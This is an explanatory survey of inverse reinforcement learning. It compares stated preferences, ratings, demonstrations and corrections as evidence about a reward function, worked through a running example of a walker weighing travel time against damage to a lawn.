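# Sources of preference data for inverse reinforcement learning, their cost and what they reveal about reward

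## Inferring a reward from three kinds of data

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, which represents what a person or other agent wants, from behaviour or from someone's judgements about behaviour. The reward function gives a number to each step of behaviour, and a higher total marks behaviour the agent wants more. Ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total.

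Consider a person who walks to the station each morning and has three routes to choose from. Route A takes 4 minutes and crosses 3 metres of lawn. Route B takes 6 minutes and crosses 1 metre. Route C takes 9 minutes and crosses none. The walker minds both the time and the damage to the grass, and the reward for a walk is

$$\text{reward} = -\,\text{minutes} - w \times \text{metres of lawn}.$$

The weight $w$ is the number of extra minutes the walker would accept to spare one metre of lawn. Its true value is 2. The learner (the program that does the inferring) does not know this and has to estimate $w$, because it will steer a delivery robot over the same paths and should do so as the walker would want. Two wrong guesses stand beside the true value here:

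| Route | Minutes | Metres of lawn | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 2 (true) | Reward if w = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 3 | −5.5 | −10 | −16 |
| B | 6 | 1 | −6.5 | −8 | −10 |
| C | 9 | 0 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

Route A is best for any $w$ below 1, B for any $w$ between 1 and 3, and C for anything higher.

The usual mathematical setting for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build it from six ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state after a given action in a given state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and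 action and on nothing earlier. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one drive or one route walked, and its total reward is $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total. For the walker, the states are places along the paths, the actions are turns, and each of A, B and C is a trajectory. (The walks are short, so the example leaves discounting out.)

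### Why infer a reward instead of writing one down

Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that a reward function is often easier to write than a full list of the steps a task requires. Writing one can still be hard, though. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give the example of a car merging into a congested freeway. A designer might give +1 to an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the nearest car in the lane, and −1 to an action that does the opposite. But this rule ignores the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add terms and tune their relative weights.

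Tuning the weights is the hard part. Most people could list what they care about in driving, but Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), asks readers to imagine deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. The walker's $w$ is a number of this sort, and few people could state theirs. Leaving something out of the reward function also does damage. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) stresses that a reinforcement learning system optimises only what the reward function contains. A designer who forgets about the lawn has in effect set $w = 0$, and the robot will take route A every time.

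A learned reward function usually carries over when the environment changes, perhaps with an extension to cover new states, whereas even a small change in how the environment responds to actions can make a copied policy useless. Arora and Doshi credit this argument to Stuart Russell. Suppose a new path opens that takes 7 minutes and avoids the lawn. A robot that has copied the walker's habit of taking B will keep taking B, while one that has learned $w = 2$ will score the new path at −7 and B at −8, and switch.

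### Early history

Russell (1998) posed the problem in the three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Imitation was part of his motive, but according to Arora and Doshi he was also interested in computational models of human and animal behaviour, where the reward is what the scientist wants to know.

The first algorithms came two years later. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Let $R$ list the reward of each state, let $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and let $a_1$ be the action that the policy picks in every state. The Gradient gives their condition as

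$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore requires that $a_1$ lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, as do many rewards that are more plausible. Ng and Russell chose among them with two rules of thumb, preferring rewards that produce a wide gap between the best action and the second best, and rewards with small entries. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, then finds the answer efficiently. But the rules of thumb reflect what the designer wants in a reward function and carry no information about the person.

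Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shifted the goal from recovering the reward to learning the behaviour it produces. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and metres for the walker. They proved that their algorithm's policy comes close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward.

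Two later versions are probabilistic, so they allow for a person who sometimes does the second-best thing, which a strict optimality condition does not. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to compute a probability for every candidate reward function, instead of selecting one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) defines one probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions, in which sequences with more reward are more likely but worse ones still occur.

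Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, then connected IRL to preference elicitation, the older problem in statistical decision theory of determining whether a decision maker prefers some events to others, and by how much. According to a footnote in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), economists had long worked on inferring utility from behaviour under that name. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treated IRL as the case where the decision maker acts in a changing environment that the analyst cannot influence. They also separated the prior belief about what the agent wants from the prior belief about how well the agent pursues it, which they thought the 2007 method had combined in an ad hoc way. Their procedure estimates both from the same behaviour.

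### Stated, elicited and observed

The evidence comes in three kinds, and the walker can supply all of them.

A stated preference is a person's judgement about options the learner presents, such as a comparison, a ranking or a rating. For example, the walker sees routes A and B on a map and says which is better. An elicited example is behaviour that a person produces on request to show what they want. The walker might lead the robot to the station the way it ought to go, or push it back on course when it strays. An observed trajectory is recorded behaviour that the person did not produce for the learner, such as a route logged by the walker's phone.

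Authors use the word "demonstration" for both elicited examples and observed trajectories. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a demonstration as something a human is asked for. Arora and Doshi apply the word to recordings of ordinary freeway traffic. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, write of route preferences that more than 25 taxi drivers "demonstrated" over 100,000 miles of collected data, though the drivers were presumably thinking about fares and traffic. The distinction matters for inference because a person who knows that a robot is learning may walk more carefully than usual or exaggerate to make a point. A commuter does neither, but may be late, on the phone, or unaware of an available route. Eliciting examples also takes up someone's time, whereas a log of observed behavior may already exist.

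Jeon and colleagues make a related distinction between information people communicate on purpose and information they "leak". Their example of a leak is shoes lined up neatly by a front door. Somebody took the trouble to arrange them, so a robot that tidies up can learn something about what the household wants without being told.

### One formula for all of them

What makes it possible to compare such different evidence is that each piece can count as a choice. Jeon and colleagues model the person as choosing from a choice set, meaning the options from which the learner assumes the person chose, with better options more likely. Write $r(c)$ for the total reward of option $c$ and $\mathcal{C}$ for the choice set. Then

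$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

The probability of a choice is proportional to exp($\beta$ × its reward), and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient $\beta$, which other papers call the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the person picks the option with higher reward. At $\beta = 0$ the walker picks each route a third of the time. With $w = 2$, the formula gives 9% for A, 67% for B and 24% for C at $\beta = 1$. Route B gets 95% at $\beta = 3$, and its probability approaches 100% as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

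Psychologists and economists have used the exponential form for decades, and Jeon and colleagues add a derivation. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Of all the probability distributions consistent with this, the exponential one has maximum entropy, which means that choosing it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that average shortfall. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. The derivation is a good reason to start with the formula when one knows little about the person, but it is not evidence that people choose this way, and in practice researchers often set $\beta$ wrongly.

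Only trajectories have rewards, so other evidence, such as a sentence or a press of an off switch, must be translated into trajectories before the formula applies. Jeon and colleagues do this with a "grounding function" that maps each option to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories. Switching a robot off maps to its trajectory so far followed by standing still, and leaving it on maps to the trajectory it was about to complete. A person who switches the robot off has, in effect, compared these two trajectories and preferred the first. The instruction "avoid the rug" maps to a uniform distribution over all trajectories that stay off the rug. Comparisons and demonstrations need no translation because their options are already trajectories.

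To get from choices back to rewards, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C})\, P(r).$$

Here $P(r)$ is the learner's belief in a reward function before the evidence, $P(r \mid c)$ is its belief afterwards, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Say the learner considers only three values of $w$, namely 0.5, 2 and 4, finds them equally likely at first, and takes $\beta$ to be 1. It now learns that the walker chose B. How far its belief should move depends on what the walker chose B *from*:

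| Candidate w | Belief before | After the walker takes B out of A, B and C | After the walker says B is better than A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 33% | 22% | 13% |
| 2 | 33% | 56% | 41% |
| 4 | 33% | 22% | 46% |

When the learner asks about A and B alone, choosing B is evidence that the walker cares about grass, but it doesn't count against the walker caring a great deal, because such a walker would prefer B even more strongly. The learner therefore rates $w = 4$ as slightly more likely than the true value. When the walker chooses B from all three routes, they also reject C, which someone with $w = 4$ would probably have taken, so the learner's belief settles on 2.

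For a faultless walker ($\beta$ infinite), the probabilities become hard constraints. The comparison allows every $w$ of at least 1, while the walk allows only values from 1 to 3. The values allowed in each case form the feasible reward set, which contains all reward functions consistent with the data collected so far.

The walk seems to be better evidence than the comparison, but its value depends on which routes the walker knew about. In the comparison, both parties know the choice set because the learner drew it on the map. In a demonstration, the learner has to assume the choice set, and the standard assumption is that the person chose from every possible trajectory. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because an assumed choice set lets the person search thousands of options that nobody could list and show, but the learner may get the set wrong. If the walker has never heard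 of route C, the walk carries no more information than the comparison did, but the learner will still compute the 56%.

Real problems also have far more than three candidates for $r$ and three routes in $\mathcal{C}$, so the exact calculation is often infeasible. Researchers approximate it or find only the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

### Cost, identifiability and regret

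How good a source of data is depends on three things. The first is collection cost, which is the human time and effort, and sometimes the money and equipment, needed to gather the data. The second is identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of that kind would single out the true reward function. Often they would not, because some reward functions lead to exactly the same data. The third is the quality of the inferred reward.

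Arora and Doshi explain that the distance between an inferred reward function and the true one is a misleading measure of quality. Doubling every reward, or adding a constant to each, changes the function greatly but leaves the optimal policy the same. Two functions that agree almost everywhere can also lead to very different behaviour if they differ at a critical moment. Counting the states in which the resulting policies disagree is no better, since one wrong action may ruin the whole task.

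Regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one, avoids these objections. A robot that infers $w = 0.5$ takes route A, which has a true reward of −10, when the best route has −8, so its regret is 2. A robot that infers $w = 4$ takes C and has a regret of only 1, even though its estimate is further from the truth than the first robot's. A robot that infers $w = 1.2$ takes B and has no regret, but only because these three paths are the only options. If there were also a 4.5-minute shortcut across 2 metres of lawn, this robot would prefer it to B and have a regret of 0.5. Identifiability therefore still matters to someone who cares only about regret, because an error in the inferred reward that is harmless in one environment can cause regret in another.

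Regret is measured against the best possible behaviour, which the person may fall short of. A walker with $\beta = 1$ takes A or C a third of the time and averages about −8.4. A robot that always takes B gets −8, which is better by the walker's own reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found this effect in simulated mazes and randomly generated MDPs, averaging over 100 runs. Policies from their main procedure lost less true reward than the demonstrators they had learned from, even when the demonstrators were close to optimal. Three earlier methods did not on average improve on the demonstrator, and were often significantly worse. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the main procedure, because the simulated demonstrators chose their actions by the formula it assumed. The experimenters had written the true reward function themselves, so they could calculate regret exactly, which no study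 of real commuters can do.

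## Stated preferences from comparisons, rankings and ratings

The smallest thing a learner can ask for is one comparison. It draws routes A and B on a map and asks which is better, and the walker says B. The learner now needs the probability of that answer under each value of $w$, which depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$r(B) - r(A) = (-6 - w) - (-4 - 3w) = 2(w - 1).$$

With only two options in the choice set, the choice formula reduces to

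$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(B) - r(A)])},$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to". This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to score items from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use the same idea, in that the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. For the walker, with $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the gap is 2 and the answer is B 88% of the time.

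The other 12% of answers can badly mislead the learner. Suppose it again starts with equal belief in $w = 0.5$, 2 and 4, and the walker mistakenly says A. Belief moves to 86% for $w = 0.5$, 14% for the true value of 2 and 0.3% for $w = 4$, so the robot crosses three metres of lawn.

Even an error-free answer provides little information, since "B over A" only shows that $w$ is at least 1. Jeon and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. A comparison also provides no information about anything its two options share. All three routes end at the station, so the learner can't infer from comparisons among them how much the walker wants to get there.

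To bound $w$ from above, the learner needs a different comparison, between B and C. The gap between them is $3 - w$, so "B over C" means that $w$ is at most 3. After both answers (and with $\beta = 1$), the learner's belief is 21% for 0.5, 55% for 2 and 23% for 4, almost the same as after observing the walker choose B from all three options.

With many answers, the usual procedure is to search for the reward function that minimises

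$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person picked the first option, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0; if they called it a tie, both are one half. A learner that gives every answer a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 per comparison, so useful models have to score below that.

### Rankings, graded answers and ratings

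A ranking fits the same formula if the learner treats it as a series of choices. Suppose the walker ranks B first, C second and A last. The learner multiplies the probability of choosing B from all three routes (67% at the true $w$) by the probability of choosing C from the remaining two (73%), which gives 49%. Statisticians call this the Plackett-Luce model. After this ranking, the probabilities of the three candidates are 1% for $w = 0.5$, 64% for $w = 2$ and 35% for $w = 4$. If the walker makes no mistakes, $w$ must be between 1.67 and 3. The lower limit rises from 1 to 1.67 because the ranking also places C above A, which requires $3w$ to be at least 5.

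People can sometimes rank only some of their options. The walker may be sure that B is best but have no view on A against C. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, handle such partial orderings by treating each item as a choice from a set that contains the item and everything the person placed below it. The likelihood of "B is best" is then the same as for a walk along B, except that the choice set is known. Brown, Ek and Mullins also prove that if the total loss is below $\log 2$, the reward function never contradicts the person's orderings, because a single reversed pair would have a probability under one half and so add more than $\log 2$ to the loss. Their tests used synthetic feedback, so the results don't show how often real people give orderings that some reward function could satisfy.

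Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) argue in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that each answer to a plain comparison gives at most one bit of information. They also object that the answer is purely relative, so a person who sees two bad trajectories can at best call them equal.

Graded answers deal with part of this. In a 2021 method by Wilde and colleagues, people place their preference on a scale from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other. Kharyal and colleagues describe this method as outperforming strict either-or answers. Suppose the walker says that B is "slightly" better than A, and the learner knows that "slightly" means a gap worth less than 3 minutes. Then $2(w-1)$ lies between 0 and 3, so this one answer confines $w$ to between 1 and 2.5. The upper limit depends entirely on knowing what the walker means by "slightly", though. If this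 walker uses the word for gaps of up to 6 minutes, the limit should have been 4.

Ratings raise the same difficulty in a sharper form. The person looks at one trajectory at a time and calls it, say, bad, neutral or good. White and colleagues (2024) turned ratings into a likelihood by scaling the predicted total reward $G$ to lie between 0 and 1 and dividing that range at boundaries $b_0, b_1, \dots, b_n$. The probability of rating class $i$ is then proportional to

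$$\exp\big(-k\,(G - b_i)(G - b_{i+1})\big),$$

where $k$ sets how sharply the classes separate. The expression peaks halfway between the two boundaries. Fitting it therefore pushes every "neutral" trajectory towards the same middle value, even if the person found some of them nearly good and others nearly bad. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, as a result, the person's true reward function is not in general among those that minimise this loss.

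Their own method uses only the order of the classes. It draws one trajectory from each class, ranks the draws by predicted reward, and averages the squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its rating. Suppose the walker rates B as good (2), C as neutral (1) and A as bad (0). A learner that tries $w = 4$ ranks C above B and gets a loss of $(1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67$. A learner that tries $w = 0.5$ ranks A highest and gets a loss of 2. The loss is zero at $w = 2$ and at every other value between 1.67 and 3. (In practice the ranks have to be smoothed approximations of whole numbers, so that a neural network can learn from small changes in them.) The main theorem is that the reward functions with minimal loss are exactly those that rank every trajectory in a higher class above every trajectory in a lower one. No other loss could narrow this set further without extra assumptions.

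The theorem requires noiseless ratings from a person whose reward function the learner can represent. Kharyal and colleagues also collected ratings from real people, but only eight. Each person rated 100 clips in one or both of two simulated robot tasks and chose how many rating classes to use; the choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a class, and they often gave different ratings to clips that scored about the same on the task's built-in reward. The researchers interpret these differences as a sign that people were expressing preferences the built-in reward omits. The differences could equally come from inconsistent rating, and the study's data can't distinguish the two explanations. Robots trained on rewards learned with the new loss still scored higher on the built-in reward than robots trained on rewards learned with White and colleagues' loss.

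Nobody in that study made comparisons, so it doesn't show whether ratings from people work better than comparisons from people. The simulated tests included comparison methods, and the new method reached higher final scores than all the other methods in four of six environments. But the simulated ratings came directly from the task's built-in reward, so they lacked the inconsistency of ratings from real people.

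### A written reward function is a statement too

A designer who writes down $w = 1.2$ is also stating what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat that weight as evidence about the intended reward, not as its definition. Their argument depends on where the designer tested the weight. On the three original paths, a robot with $w = 1.2$ takes B, which satisfies the designer. A robot with any weight between 1 and 3 would also have taken B, so the designer had no reason to prefer 1.2 to 2.5.

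In the formal version, the designer picks a written reward $\tilde r$ with probability

$$P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,r(\xi)\,]\big), \qquad \xi \text{ planned with } \tilde r \text{ in } \tilde M,$$

where $\tilde M$ is the environment the designer had in mind, $\xi$ is the trajectory the robot takes there, and $r$ is the true reward. It is the choice formula again, with written rewards as the options and the behaviour they produce as the thing of value. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about $r$. The exact calculation is expensive because it involves a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One shortcut is to run the written reward in $\tilde M$, pretend that an expert demonstrated the resulting behaviour $\beta$ times, and apply ordinary IRL. The more the robot trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to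 have seen.

A robot that takes the penalty of 1.2 per metre literally prefers the 4.5-minute shortcut across 2 metres of lawn to B. A robot that has inferred only that the penalty is between 1 and 3, and plans for the worst case, scores the shortcut at −10.5 and B at −9, so it avoids the shortcut. If the new path runs through a flower bed and none of the test paths did, what the designer wrote is consistent with any penalty for trampling flowers, so the cautious robot treats the flower bed as possibly terrible.

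Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map held dirt, grass and a target, and the robot's later maps were 5% lava. Robots that inferred the intended reward and planned cautiously entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw sensor features. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer defined the reward on a terrain classifier's output. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. The cautious robots had a harder inference to make because the classifier had already sorted the terrain into types.

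All the designers were simulated. Some of the written rewards were random and the rest used preset numbers, so the tests provide no evidence about the mistakes that human designers make, which may well be biased in one direction. Caution also has a drawback, since the robot that avoids lava would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Collecting more statements narrows the uncertainty. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments and the learner combines them. If the walker's designer also wrote a weight for a site that has only B and the shortcut, and the robot using that weight took B, the learner could infer that $w$ is between 1.5 and 3.

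### From 700 comparisons to language models

Writing a reward function requires programming skill. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a method that non-experts could use for tasks where people could recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. For example, a person cannot easily show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip.

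Three processes ran at once. The robot practised, using the current estimate of the reward. A person compared pairs of clips from that practice, each 1 to 2 seconds long. The neural network that estimated the reward was refitted to all the comparisons so far, using the loss above. On eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were mixed. The backflip took 900 comparisons, which the experimenters made themselves. These are historical figures from small tasks, and each result with human labels comes from a single run.

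Judges had to keep comparing clips while the system trained. When the experimenters collected all the comparisons at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The early clips did not show this behaviour, so the learned reward did not penalise it.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for slips. In the original formula, the probability of an error approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. They assumed that people answer uniformly at random 10% of the time. If the walker slips and says A, $w = 4$ keeps a probability of 6%, compared with 0.3% under the original formula, so a few correct answers can still bring its probability back up.

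They chose comparisons over scores because they found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than absolute scores. According to Kharyal and colleagues, White and colleagues found that people needed less effort to give ratings than comparisons. These findings are compatible, because people can find ratings easy to give even if they use the same number differently from one clip to the next.

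Developers of language models adopted the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A labeller reads a prompt and two or more responses and says which is better, and developers train a reward model to predict these judgements. Each whole response counts as one step, so the "trajectory" has a length of one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that, to their knowledge, comparisons of multi-turn exchanges had not yet become common in training. Kharyal and colleagues note that other work from 2025 has moved beyond either-or choices to graded feedback.

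Labellers of language-model responses disagree with each other, and a raw agreement rate is hard to interpret. Two walkers who both have $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ want exactly the same thing, but they give the same answer about A and B only 79% of the time, and about B and C only 61%. If one of them has $w = 0.5$ instead, agreement on A and B falls to 32%. A middling rate could therefore come from careless labellers, close calls, or people who want different things, and only repeating questions to the same person would distinguish these.

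The distinction matters because the standard fit assumes one reward function for everybody. Suppose half of a large group has $w = 0.5$ and the other half has $w = 2$. Together they choose B over A 57% of the time, and a learner that treats them as one person with $\beta = 1$ infers $w = 1.15$, a value nobody in the group holds.

Some evidence suggests that real labelling has this problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues in which labellers had wide discretion in interpreting principles such as "helpful" and "harmless", and their judgements often varied. They also cite work by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from those answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Such a label reflects what the person wants the system to do, which may differ from what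 the person would do. For a delivery robot, what the person wants it to do may be more useful to know, but a learner that pools such labels with observed walks would be mixing two reward functions.

### The reward collected or the quality of the decisions

When the walker compares whole routes from the same door to the same station, it is fairly clear what they are judging. It is less clear when they compare clips. Suppose two clips each show two minutes of walking, none of it on the lawn. In one, the walker sets out along route B. In the other, they set out in the wrong direction and will have to come back. The total reward in each clip is −2, so a learner that sums rewards predicts that people will pick each clip half the time, but most people would surely pick the one that heads for the station.

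Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips by regret, by which they mean how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best available. (This is the same idea as the regret of a robot, applied to a fragment of behaviour.) When actions have certain outcomes,

$$\text{regret}(\text{clip}) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

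where $V^*$ is the best total reward obtainable from a place onwards. From the door $V^*$ is −8. The clip along B leaves −6 to come, so its regret is $-8 - (-2 - 6) = 0$. The clip in the wrong direction leaves −10, so its regret is 4. Putting these into the logistic formula in place of reward gives a 98% preference for the clip along B. The older model, which adds up the reward in the clip, goes by the name of partial return. The two models agree whenever both trajectories start in the same place and run to the end of the task, with no chance involved, which is why the difference never came up with whole routes.

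Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid to test which model fits people better. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move paid 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, and the van gained an extra 1 for a coin and lost an extra 1 for a roadblock. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, first learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting the sheep left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

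The average loss on held-out answers was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. This means the models gave a typical answer a probability of about 54% and 57% respectively. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. A more direct test looked at pairs with the same difference in collected reward. People's answers still correlated with how much each clip had improved the van's prospects (a rank correlation of at least 0.3, for the two differences with enough data). Partial return cannot explain this correlation. Christiano and colleagues' labellers seem to have judged clips similarly in the racing game Enduro, where they tended to favour any progress towards overtaking a car.

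How much the choice of model matters depends on the amount of data. When Knox and colleagues split the answers into small training sets of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, rewards learned with the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned with partial return. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the experimenters had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help partial return, and without it, rewards learned with that model produced worse-than-random driving.

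The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is doubtful when they don't know the task well. The experiment also could not show whether people judge the decisions in a clip or the change in prospects, because the delivery game involved no chance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision but ended up in an excellent position. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore distinguish a third model, in which people judge the change in expected reward from the start of the clip to its end, including any change due to luck. In a game without chance, this model makes the same predictions as the regret model, so the 1,812 answers support both equally.

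A learner that assumes the wrong model of how people judge will systematically misread their answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. In the walker's case, the learner infers from a 98% preference between two clips of equal length that the walker dislikes the streets on the far side of the house by an extra 2 per minute. A robot with that reward will avoid those streets even when its errand leads there.

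People may have no fixed way of comparing clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people in the delivery game to different instructions and displays. Showing each clip's partial return moved answers towards the partial return model, and showing its regret moved them towards the regret model, though nobody told the subjects to use the numbers. Training people beforehand to judge by either measure also moved their answers towards the matching model, with ten people per group. When the experimenters trained people on the delivery game and then tested them on a spaceship game with different rewards, only those who had learned partial return carried it over. The experimenters suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to work out. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some models and settings.

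The original dispute is therefore less about how people compare and more about what to ask them. The answer "this one is better" has a definite meaning only if the person is answering the question the learner assumes, and the experiments suggest that an interface can ensure this to a fair degree.

### Answers that cost nothing

Statements have a further weakness that economists call hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay for something and what they do pay when the money is real. Similarly, a walker looking at the map might like the idea of walking on grass and say that C is better than B, then take B on a cold morning. This walker answers as if $w$ were 4 but walks as if it were 2. Asking more questions only makes the learner more confident in 4, because all the answers are biased in the same direction.

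Economists' figures for the size of the gap don't transfer directly to trajectories, because they compare two sums of money and a comparison of routes contains no sum to scale down. The bias also affects only some questions. The walker says "B over A" whether $w$ is 2 or 4, so that answer is probably safe, but the choice between B and C goes wrong. The economists' worry seems to apply fully when the labeller would bear the drawback of the better option, as the walker does with the extra minutes. A contractor who judges backflips gives up nothing either way and makes no later purchase that could contradict the answer. The delivery-game experiments can't measure the gap, because Knox and colleagues told their subjects what everything was worth in dollars, and nobody had to spend any.

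The walker's answers can be checked directly against their walks. Under the choice formula, adding route A to the options does not change the odds between B and C. With $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the walker should therefore favour B over C in 73% of answers on the map, and take B on 73% of the mornings when they take either B or C. If they favour C on the map but take B more often in the phone's log, either their answers overstate how much they value the grass or something else, such as running late, is distorting their choice of route.

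## Examples produced on request

When the walker leads the robot to the station along route B, the learner treats B as a choice from every possible trajectory. If $\Xi$ is the set of all trajectories and $\xi_D$ is the one the walker shows, a faultless demonstration means that

$$r(\xi_D) \ge r(\xi) \quad \text{for every } \xi \in \Xi.$$

This gives one inequality per alternative, so a single walk along B sets both the lower limit on $w$, 1, and the upper limit, 3. If the walker also knows about the 4.5-minute shortcut across 2 metres of lawn, the same walk raises the lower limit to 1.5, although nobody mentioned it.

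The alternatives to a demonstration also include walks that never reach the station, so a demonstration can show that the walker wants to get there, which a comparison among A, B and C cannot. Jeon and colleagues show this in a small grid with a rug and a goal, where a demonstration rules out rewards under which reaching the goal is bad.

Nobody can list every trajectory in a realistic problem, so learners often treat a demonstration as a series of smaller choices, one per step. Let $Q_w(s,a)$ be the highest total reward obtainable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The probability of the whole demonstration is then

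$$P(\xi_D \mid w) = \prod_t \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_w(s_t,a_t))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q_w(s_t,b))}.$$

A 20-step demonstration with four possible actions at each step gives 60 inequalities, one for each action the person did not choose. Many of them will be redundant, just as $w \ge 1$ adds nothing to $w \ge 1.5$.

### Pushes and stops

A person can also let the robot act and intervene only when something goes wrong. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, follow Jeon and colleagues in translating each intervention into trajectories:

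| What the person does | What the learner takes to be better | What it takes to be worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leads the robot along a whole route | The route shown | Every other route |
| Returns an improved version of the robot's route | The improved route | The robot's route |
| Pushes the robot aside | The robot's route, bent through the new position | The robot's route |
| Presses the stop button | The route so far, then standing still | The route the robot was about to complete |

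A push changes the robot's position at only one moment, so the learner has to work out the rest of the route the person wanted. Jeon and colleagues describe a method that searches for the trajectory closest to the original that has the same start and end and passes through the new position at the time of the push. It measures distance in a way that links neighbouring moments, so the route bends smoothly around the push. If it used ordinary distance at each moment, the result would be the old route with one sudden jump.

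Suppose the robot sets out along A and the walker pushes it onto B. The learner infers that $w \ge 1$, as it would if it had asked the walker to compare A and B, but it did not have to generate B itself. Larian and colleagues take one inequality from each push. Jeon and colleagues get more from each push by comparing the corrected route with the routes that every other possible push would have produced. With either method, a push reveals nothing about the goal, because the corrected route ends where the original did.

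Stops are easier to misread. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to the walker, the learner knows this, and the walker presses the button when the robot reaches the edge of the lawn on route A. Over the four minutes that A takes, standing still earns −4 and finishing earns $10 - 4 - 3w$. The learner therefore infers that $w$ is at least 3.33, and the robot will use route C from then on. But a walker with $w = 2$ may have pressed the button to restart the robot on B, which is worth more than standing still or finishing A. The learner considered only those two options and left out restarting on B.

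### Why a good lesson can differ from good performance

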